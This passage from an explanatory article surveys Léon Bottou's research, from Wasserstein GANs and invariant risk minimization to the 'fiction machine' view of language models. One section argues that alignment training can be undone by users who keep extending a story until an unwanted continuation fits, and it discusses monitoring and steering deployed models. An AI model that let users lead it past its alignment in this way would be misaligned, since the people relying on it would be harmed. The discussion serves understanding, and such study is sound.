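At Facebook, Bottou worked with Martin Arjovsky of New York University on training generative adversarial networks (GANs), another problem about differences between distributions. A GAN has a generator, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones. The generator learns from the discriminator's output, but training was known to be unstable. Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, attributed part of the instability to how the usual method measures the gap between real and generated images. In their simplest example, the real data lie on one line and the generated data on a parallel line. The usual measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, has the same value however far apart the lines are, so it provides no gradient to follow. They replaced it with the earth-mover (or Wasserstein) distance,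 the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, which shrinks steadily as the lines get closer. On pictures of bedrooms, training became more stable, and the loss fell as the images improved, so researchers could use it to judge progress. The method needs a network whose output never changes too steeply. They enforced this by keeping every weight within a small range, which they called "a clearly terrible way" to do it. Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues (2017), in *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs*, replaced the limit with a penalty on steep gradients, which worked better.

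### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky, Bottou and Ishaan Gulrajani then joined David Lopez-Paz, a researcher at Facebook, to work on spurious correlations. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) describes a network that learns to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training pictures stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so it learns to classify the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. But if the pictures come from two countries, and 80% of the cows stand on grass in one and 90% in the other, the link between cows and grass varies while the link between cows and their shape stays the same. Engineers usually destroy this clue by mixing all the data together. The four wrote that "when shuffling, we destroy information" about how the data change from one source to another.

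The idea of looking for stable relations came from Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, who published invariant causal prediction in 2016. They consider several environments, each a set of circumstances with its own distribution, and search for a group of variables that predicts the answer in the same way in all of them. Changing other parts of a system should not change how causes produce the answer, so a stable relation is evidence of a causal one.

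A small example from the 2019 paper shows how this works. A variable X₁ causes Y, which in turn causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise with variance σ²
X₂ = Y + noise with variance 1

σ² is 10 in one environment and 20 in another. The best prediction of Y from both variables gives X₂ a coefficient of 10/11 in the first environment and 20/21 in the second. Only the prediction from X₁ alone has the same coefficient in both, which is 1. It is less accurate in training, but it keeps working if someone sets X₂ to a million.

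The method of Peters and his colleagues tests groups of measured variables, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of variables. It is also hard to apply to photographs, because no single pixel causes a picture to show a cow. Invariant risk minimization (IRM) instead learns a representation Φ, which turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into a prediction. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM chooses Φ and w to

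minimize Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), where w must be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment

This is very hard to compute, since checking the condition for each candidate Φ means solving another training problem in each environment. The practical version, IRMv1, lets Φ produce the whole prediction and multiplies it by a number w fixed at 1:

minimize Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ · (slope of Rᵉ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ]

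The slope is zero if making all the predictions a little stronger or weaker would not reduce the loss in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method becomes ordinary training on the pooled data.

Arjovsky and his co-authors tested IRMv1 on handwritten digits, which they colored red or green. The task was to say whether a digit was below 5, but they deliberately made a quarter of the labels wrong, so a digit's shape matched its label only 75% of the time. The color agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% of the time in the test environment.

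The penalty discourages predictions based on color here. With labels of −1 and +1, the prediction from color with the lowest squared error is ±0.6 in the first training environment and ±0.8 in the second, so no single prediction rule based on color is best in both. The best prediction from shape is ±0.5 in each environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
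| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on gray images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible without color | 75% | 75% |

A network trained the ordinary way relied on color and did far worse than guessing when the relation reversed. IRM came within about six points of a network trained without color. However, the comparison favored IRM, because Arjovsky and colleagues chose its settings partly by using results from the test environment, which a real user would not have.

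The 2019 paper also proves that linear IRM can find relations that hold in unseen environments if the training environments are varied and numerous enough. The number required grows with the size of the representation, although two environments were often sufficient in practice. There was no such proof for nonlinear models, which include neural networks.

### What the critics found

Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, studied data with some features whose relation to the label is the same everywhere and others whose relation varies. They found that, for linear models, IRM finds the best stable predictor if there are more environments than dimensions in the varying features. Otherwise, it relies on the varying features. A photograph can have a great many varying features, but few datasets come from more than a handful of environments. More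 examples from the same environments would not help, since the analysis already assumes infinitely many examples from each.

Their result for nonlinear models is worse for IRM. They construct a predictor that behaves almost exactly like the stable one on the training data and almost satisfies the IRM objective. Far from the training data, it behaves like an ordinarily trained predictor, and its accuracy falls almost to zero if the varying relations reverse. The proof shows that such a predictor exists, not that training would find it, but its existence means that a good score on the IRM objective guarantees little.

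Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found that the practical form of IRM failed on a problem almost identical to the colored digits. They reduced each image to two bits, one for shape and one for color. This time shape was the better guide in training, agreeing with the label 90% of the time. Color agreed 80% of the time in one training environment, 75% in the other and only 10% in the test environment. The original form of IRM had a test loss of 0.18, and ordinary training, which uses no invariance penalty, had 0.28. The practical form did worse than both, with a loss of 0.38.

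The cause is the shortcut in IRMv1, which checks only whether rescaling all the predictions together would help. In this problem, a model can be slightly too confident when shape and color agree and too cautious when they disagree. The two errors cancel in both environments, so the penalty is zero even though the model still uses color. Adding similar environments does not remove this solution. Bottou supplied part of the analysis, as Kamath and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. When they trained real networks on colored images with these proportions, IRMv1 did about as well as ordinary training, rather than worse. With the original proportions, it still did clearly better.

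Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, two of IRM's inventors, ran the broadest practical comparison in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). Their benchmark, DomainBed, had seven image datasets and nine training methods, including IRM. They hid one environment at a time, trained on the others and repeated the whole study three times, which required 45,900 networks. Carefully implemented ordinary training matched or beat the best published results. On PACS, whose images come in several visual styles, it averaged 85.7% accuracy, compared with the previous best of 84.5%. Part of that gain may have come from larger networks and from randomly altering the training images. Even so, ordinary training could deliver improvements that earlier papers had often attributed to special methods.

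Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also argued that a method is incomplete without a rule for choosing its settings. Choosing them is difficult for an unseen environment, because there are no examples from it to tune on.

In his 2023 slides for a lecture, *Intelligence artificielle*, Bottou wrote that invariant learning sometimes brought a small improvement on real problems, but that the results fell short of his hopes and always required delicate tuning. He concluded that such objectives are "just too hard to optimize reliably". Difficulty with optimization explains only some of the failures, because Kamath and colleagues assumed perfect optimization when they calculated the losses for the two-bit problem.

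### Rich features

Bottou responded by changing the features available to the training method. In *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma*, Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou (2022) first tested nine methods, including IRMv1, on the colored digits. All nine failed from a random start, whatever the strength of the penalty. They did better after a period of ordinary training, but too much of it could lower accuracy by more than 20 points. The researchers then started six methods from the correct solution, a network that had learned only shape, and set the penalties to their maximum. Training still moved the networks back toward using color. The penalties were strong enough to make training unreliable but didn't keep a good solution in place.

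Ordinary training adds to the problem by discarding features that seem redundant. Once color explains the labels well enough, SGD has little reason to develop shape as well. Zhang, a doctoral student at New York University, and his co-authors therefore trained a series of networks:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, and divide the examples into those it gets right and those it gets wrong.
2. Train a new network to keep the loss low on both groups. The old features fail on one of them, so the new network has to find others.
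3. Repeat if needed, adding the new groups to the old ones.
4. Train one final network to reproduce the predictions of all the earlier ones, so that it contains all their features.

An engineer can then freeze these features and train only a simple classifier on top. The main practical test was Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue from five hospitals. The task is to detect whether the center of each image contains a tumor. The networks were trained on about 302,000 images from three hospitals and tested on about 85,000 from another, where equipment and procedures could differ.

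| Test | Training method | Accuracy from the usual start | Accuracy with frozen rich features |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colored digits | Ordinary | 27.3% | 35.6% |
| Colored digits | IRM | 68.9% | 69.9% |
| Tumor images | Ordinary | 66.6% | 78.2% |
| Tumor images | IRM | 68.6% | 78.0% |

On the tumor images, rich features raised the accuracy of ordinary training by almost 12 points. Accuracy also varied much less, with the standard deviation across five runs falling from 9.8 points to 2.6. The IRM penalty brought no further improvement. In his slides, Bottou concludes that the features inside a network "might matter more than invariant training".

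On the colored digits, by contrast, the rich features included shape, but ordinary training still relied on color because color predicted the training labels better. Only a comparison between environments could identify shape as the stable feature. The tumor images apparently had no misleading feature that strong, and the classifier instead lacked a wide enough choice of features. More rounds do not always help, since a third round on the tumor images found weaker features and reduced the accuracy of ordinary training to 72.9%.

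### Recent uses of invariance

Researchers still use IRM, often as a component or a point of comparison. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) uses it as one of the baselines for a new method of handling distribution shift. *Generalizable Multimodal Large Language Model Editing via Invariant Trajectory Learning* (2026) adapts it to edit models that process both text and images, and *Unsupervised Representation Learning* (2025) applies it to learning without labels.

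*Automatic, Debiased, and Invariant Counterfactual Generation under General Interventions* (2026) combines IRM with the kind of question Bottou studied at Bing. The method generates outcomes that might have followed a different intervention, and uses IRM to keep the generator reliable across environments. A theorem shows that it approaches the best invariant generator in the chosen class. The remaining error comes partly from inaccuracy in estimating other quantities from the data and partly from enforcing stability. But the theorem assumes that the penalty closely approximates true invariance, and Kamath and colleagues had shown that this assumption can fail for IRMv1 even with two bits of input.

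## Language models as fiction machines, and what he says about AI

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In a seminar at the Collège de France in Paris on February 3, 2023, Bottou raised the idea that an LLM trained on everything ever written might never meet anything unfamiliar, so distribution shift would no longer be a problem. He commented, "Maybe not a great idea!" By then some people were claiming that LLMs were growing into full artificial intelligences, and he wanted to know how to check that claim.

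### The taxi driver

Bottou distinguished two ways of trusting a system. One is to model its internal mechanism mathematically and prove that it meets a specification. The other is to record how it has performed and draw statistical conclusions. He illustrated the difference with taxi drivers, whom passengers trust without inspecting their brains. Passengers rely instead on a driving license (a record of a performance test), a taxi license (a record of a knowledge test) and a clean police record.

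Proving that a program can or cannot do a task requires an exact definition of the task. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a class of simple neural networks could not tell whether a shape is all in one piece, although a short conventional program provably can. "All in one piece" has a compact mathematical definition. Nobody has such a definition for looking like a mouse or a piece of cheese, though people find these much easier to judge, so nobody can prove whether a program recognizes them, however well engineers understand the program.

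A past record has a different weakness, since it is harder to interpret when the driver is a robot. People can interpret a human driver's record because they know a lot about humans. If the record mentions too much beer, they know what that means for a person, but not what it would mean for a robot. Knowing how a system works therefore helps even people who judge it only by its results.

Bottou thought that neither proof nor testing could settle whether LLMs were intelligent. A proof would need a specification of intelligence and an adequate model of what happens inside an LLM, and neither existed. Tests covered too little of what people might ask, and nobody could be sure that the test questions were not in the training data. He said the remaining evidence, anecdotes, can mislead "both ways", since an LLM could hold a brilliant conversation without being intelligent or make a silly mistake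 despite being intelligent.

### *Borges and AI*

*Borges and AI* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2023) offers another way to think about these systems, replacing the AI of "our dreams or nightmares" with images from the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. Bottou traces those dreams back to the golden maidens in Homer. He and Bernhard Schölkopf, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, began the essay in mid-2022 because Bottou was troubled by the confusion between this imagined AI and the actual technology.

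It starts from an imaginary collection of every text that a human could read and at least superficially understand, whether or not anyone has written it. A machine reads the words on a paper tape, picks at random one place in the collection where the same words occur, and prints the word that follows there. Then it repeats the process with the longer text. The chance of printing a word w is therefore

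P(w | tape) = occurrences of the tape's text followed by w / all occurrences of the tape's text

If "door" follows nine in ten occurrences of "a stranger knocks at the", the machine prints "door" nine times in ten. Bottou and Schölkopf call this a perfect language model. To make it a chatbot, they add a special symbol that switches control of the tape between the machine and the user. The formula is informal because the collection of texts is infinite, and a ratio of two infinite counts has no definite value until someone assigns each text a weight.

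Real LLMs only approximate this machine, much as a computer approximates π. Bottou and Schölkopf suggest that they do so by learning transformations, such as changing a sentence's tense or renaming the characters in a story. The linguist Zellig Harris had argued that a few basic forms and a set of transformations could generate every English sentence. In Bottou and Schölkopf's account, a model learns the forms and the transformations together during training, slowly at first and then faster, because each known similarity between two phrases gives clues about the sentences around them. The essay presents this as a way of understanding training and reports no experiments to test it.

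Every word on the tape narrows what can plausibly follow. Bottou and Schölkopf call this constraint narrative necessity, and they argue that neither truth nor intention matters to the machine's operation. A good continuation of a Sherlock Holmes story, for example, has to respect that Holmes lives on Baker Street, even though he never existed. The machine fills gaps with inventions that fit the text. Engineers call the false ones hallucinations, but the same process also produces the true ones.

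This premise describes how the machine chooses words, but we can infer little from it about how often the machine will be right. The most likely continuation of a careful encyclopedia article is mostly accurate, but nothing on the tape marks the errors. Bottou and Schölkopf compare this to Borges's story *The Library of Babel*, in which the library holds its true catalogue alongside thousands of false ones, and no reader can tell which one is true.

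Some of Borges's librarians search for their "Vindication", a book that justifies their lives. Chatbot users find theirs easily, because the model continues a text that includes their own words. If a user writes like a professor correcting a mediocre student, the natural continuation is a mediocre student's answer, which confirms the professor's low opinion. A user who seems to wonder whether the machine is sentient gets replies in the style of science fiction. In the seminar, Bottou compared such users to "primitive men who see a mirror for the first time".

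Bottou and Schölkopf conclude that people may need separate "verification machines" to check the stories against reality, including mundane facts such as train timetables. They note in a footnote that science also separates inventing theories from running experiments that try to refute them. They leave open whether a single machine could do both.

### Alignment, control and danger

Alignment means training or steering a model so that it behaves as people intend. Bottou and Schölkopf compare those who attempt it to Borges's Purifiers, who roam the library destroying the books they consider worthless. Some people who align models want to remove ideas they think nobody should express even in fiction. Many more need a service tied to the real world. A travel agent should not send customers to imaginary resorts, and a military system should not fire real missiles at imaginary threats. Bottou and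 Schölkopf grant that the reasons for alignment are often compelling.

Bottou and Schölkopf object that both groups are working against the nature of the machine. The collection contains undesirable continuations as well as desirable ones. Engineers can make the undesirable ones less likely by training on approved dialogues or by rewarding the answers that people prefer, but a user can keep adding to the story until an unwanted continuation fits again. Bottou and Schölkopf therefore expect that more effective alignment might require someone to monitor models in use and steer what they write. If almost everyone thinks with the help of language models, whoever steers the models gains "a power over what we think". They doubt that such a power can exist without being misused.

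The first half of this argument is strongest for the perfect language model, which by definition contains every plausible text. In a real network, training changes how likely each text is, and the essay does not measure by how much. A 2026 paper, *Alignment Pretraining*, suggests that the effect can be large. According to rhorst's *Machining Friction*, the researchers added made-up stories about AI systems to the training text, and the models then behaved in new situations much as the AIs in the stories had. This fits the idea that a model bases its behavior on stories, but it also suggests that people who choose the stories can achieve more than the Purifiers did.

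The second half depends on how many people control the models. In *Two lessons from ICLR 2025*, a post about a machine learning conference, Bottou favors models that anyone can download. He praises Meta's Llama and DeepSeek for releasing their designs and weights, and calls closed models "useless for research purposes". The reasons he gives concern science and the risk to businesses that depend on someone else's service, but wide access would also make it harder for one company to steer what everybody reads. Meta employed him at the time, and he acknowledged that working for a lab that published its research gave him "a guilty satisfaction" when he questioned colleagues elsewhere.

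Bottou dislikes science-fiction imagery of AI, but he doesn't claim that AI is safe. The essay mentions machines that rebel and machines that destroy the world in pursuit of a trivial goal, and says that people should first ask whether such pictures describe the technology. It doesn't estimate the risk of extinction or propose regulations. It stresses the danger that people will hand over their thinking to a machine that is indifferent to truth and that others can manipulate. In 2025 Bottou wrote that "both good and bad things can and will happen".

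### Why invention matters

*The Fiction Machine* (Bottou and Schölkopf, 2025), an article for the mathematics newspaper *SIAM News*, puts more weight on the value of made-up stories than the earlier essay did. Bottou says it also adds points about "the curse of alignment and the machine within the machine". He doesn't define either phrase in his summary, but he does object there that researchers spend great effort on aligning models and chasing hallucinations while ignoring that the ability to invent is "key to intelligence".

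Bottou gives the example of a historical battle. Someone may know all the facts about it, but to understand it they have to imagine what would have happened if the general had chosen differently or the weather had been better. Few people can draw on personal experience for this, so they use what they have read about battles, including fiction, and he concludes that humans are fiction machines too.

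The alternatives are counterfactuals, like the ones he estimated for Bing's advertisements. The researchers at Bing could check their estimates against real results, but nobody can rerun a battle to check an account of how it might have gone. A plausible account may suggest a cause, but it takes other evidence to show that the cause was real.

### Memory Mosaics

In the 2023 seminar, Bottou also called for a mathematical explanation of how LLMs adapt and combine what they have memorized. His later work on Memory Mosaics addresses part of that problem with a network whose workings are easier to follow. Zhang, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Mosaics*, built it from associative memories, which store pairs of keys and values. A key summarizes the recent input, and its value summarizes what came next. To make a prediction, a memory compares the current key k with every stored key kᵢ and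 averages the stored values vᵢ, giving more weight to the closer matches:

prediction = Σ vᵢ · exp(β k·kᵢ) / Σ exp(β k·kᵢ)

The constant β sets how strongly the memory favors close matches. When the next input arrives, the memory stores the new pair. Training teaches the memory which features to compare and which to predict, but the pairs come from the text itself, since the memory is empty at the start of each text. The approach resembles Bottou's local learning of 1992, in which similar examples were also used only after a query arrived, to answer it.

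Transformers, the networks behind nearly all LLMs, use a very similar formula in a step called attention. But in a Memory Mosaic, the stored value already includes what came next. So if a name appears a second time, a single layer can look up the word that followed it the first time. A transformer needs at least two layers of attention to do this.

Zhang and his co-authors illustrate a further advantage with three moons orbiting a planet. One astronomer keeps a single table of all three positions and must wait until the arrangement repeats. Another keeps a table for each moon and waits only for the slowest to complete its orbit. If the moons take 4, 5 and 7 days, the first astronomer needs 140 days of records and the second needs 7. The researchers trained two networks, each with 54 parameters, on such systems. The network with one memory behaved like the first astronomer. The one with three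 memories learned to use a separate memory for each moon, and its error dropped every time another moon completed an orbit. It could then predict arrangements that were missing from its training data, because the data already included each moon's individual positions.

In *Memory Mosaics at scale*, Zhang and Bottou (2025) enlarged a modified version to about 10 billion parameters and trained it on a trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It matched transformers in recalling knowledge from training and did significantly better at carrying out new tasks when in use. On those tasks it also beat a transformer trained on eight trillion tokens. This is good evidence that the design learns efficiently from the text it is given, but weaker evidence that researchers can understand a large model, because the clear division of labor in the moons example came from a network with only 54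 parameters.

### Checked proofs and agents

Mathematics has a working example of the separate verification that Bottou and Schölkopf proposed. Mathematicians can write proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof, which combines a language model with learning by trial and error, produced Lean proofs for three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. Lean will reject a step that looks right but is wrong, so mathematicians don't have to trust the language model that wrote it.

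This works because a theorem has an exact statement. Most questions people ask a chatbot are more like the mouse and the cheese, and no program can check the answers so strictly. Checking a proof also doesn't show how the model found it. Text that merely resembled mathematics would almost never pass, so the fiction-machine view still has to account for models' ability to produce valid arguments. In spring 2025 Bottou said that much effort had brought "limited successes" on tasks such as mathematical exercises, and he contrasted this with models' near-perfect fluency as storytellers. Models have become much better at mathematics since then.

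Others who stress the fluency of LLMs draw different conclusions from it. Psychology Today's *AI as a Fiction Machine* (2026) adopts Bottou's view and credits LLMs with reasoning about situations far from their training data, but doubts that they can handle theories that require new concepts. Yann LeCun, Bottou's collaborator since the 1980s, is harsher. He said in April 2026 that systems that manipulate language "fool us into thinking they are smart" and that human-like intelligence needs a new approach, according to Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026). Proofs that pass a strict checker are hard to explain by fluency alone, but they do not settle whether human-like intelligence needs a new approach, because human intelligence involves much more than proving theorems.

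Yoshua Bengio, who worked with Bottou on the check reader, hopes to build truthfulness into the model itself. Wiblin, introducing a podcast with Bengio, says his guest's "Scientist AI" would learn to model what is true instead of predicting what a person would say. If it works, it will be the middle ground between fiction and verification that *Borges and AI* left open.

The claim that intention plays no part looks weaker for agents, which are models that carry out tasks by using software and online accounts. On Bottou's account, an agent could be a character whose goals belong to the story. But engineers also train agents by rewarding completed tasks, which was not part of how the machine with the tape was made, and describing agents in terms of goals may predict their behavior better than describing them in terms of plausible text. Bottou and Schölkopf note that a user can rewind the tape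 and try another path, but rewinding would not undo an email that an agent has already sent.

### From building to understanding

Bottou now treats the fiction machine as a research program. In the abstract of a 2026 talk published by the New York Academy of Sciences, he calls it an idealized model of modern AI and asks how to define it more rigorously, what it can compute and how it compares with logic and mathematical reasoning. He also asks whether people can use it to draw conclusions about the real world when the truth does not constrain its output.

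In his 2025 post, Bottou argued that a sound scientific way to discuss artificial intelligence would also be a way to discuss human thought, and would change every art and science that involves human thought. He compared the result to the invention of writing, and considered the contest over Google's search business small next to it.

He gave the same reason for leaving FAIR. In *Joining the Flatiron Institute*, Bottou (2026) asks which letter of "AI" matters more. Entrepreneurs care about the "A", he writes, because an artificial intelligence is one they can own or sell. He borrows from the economist Joseph Schumpeter to describe their motives, which include the joy of creating and the wish to found "a private kingdom". Bottou thinks the "I" matters more. People still cannot define intelligence precisely, but they now have machines that "display some level of intelligence", a more generous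 description than he gave in 2023. Researchers know more about how these machines operate than about their own thinking, so they can use the machines as models of intelligence in general. He expects this knowledge to outlast any business, and concludes that "understanding AI is more important than just building it". The Flatiron Institute suits this aim because it develops computational methods for mathematics and the sciences, and AI is a kind of computational mathematics. He can also watch there how AI changes the way scientists work.
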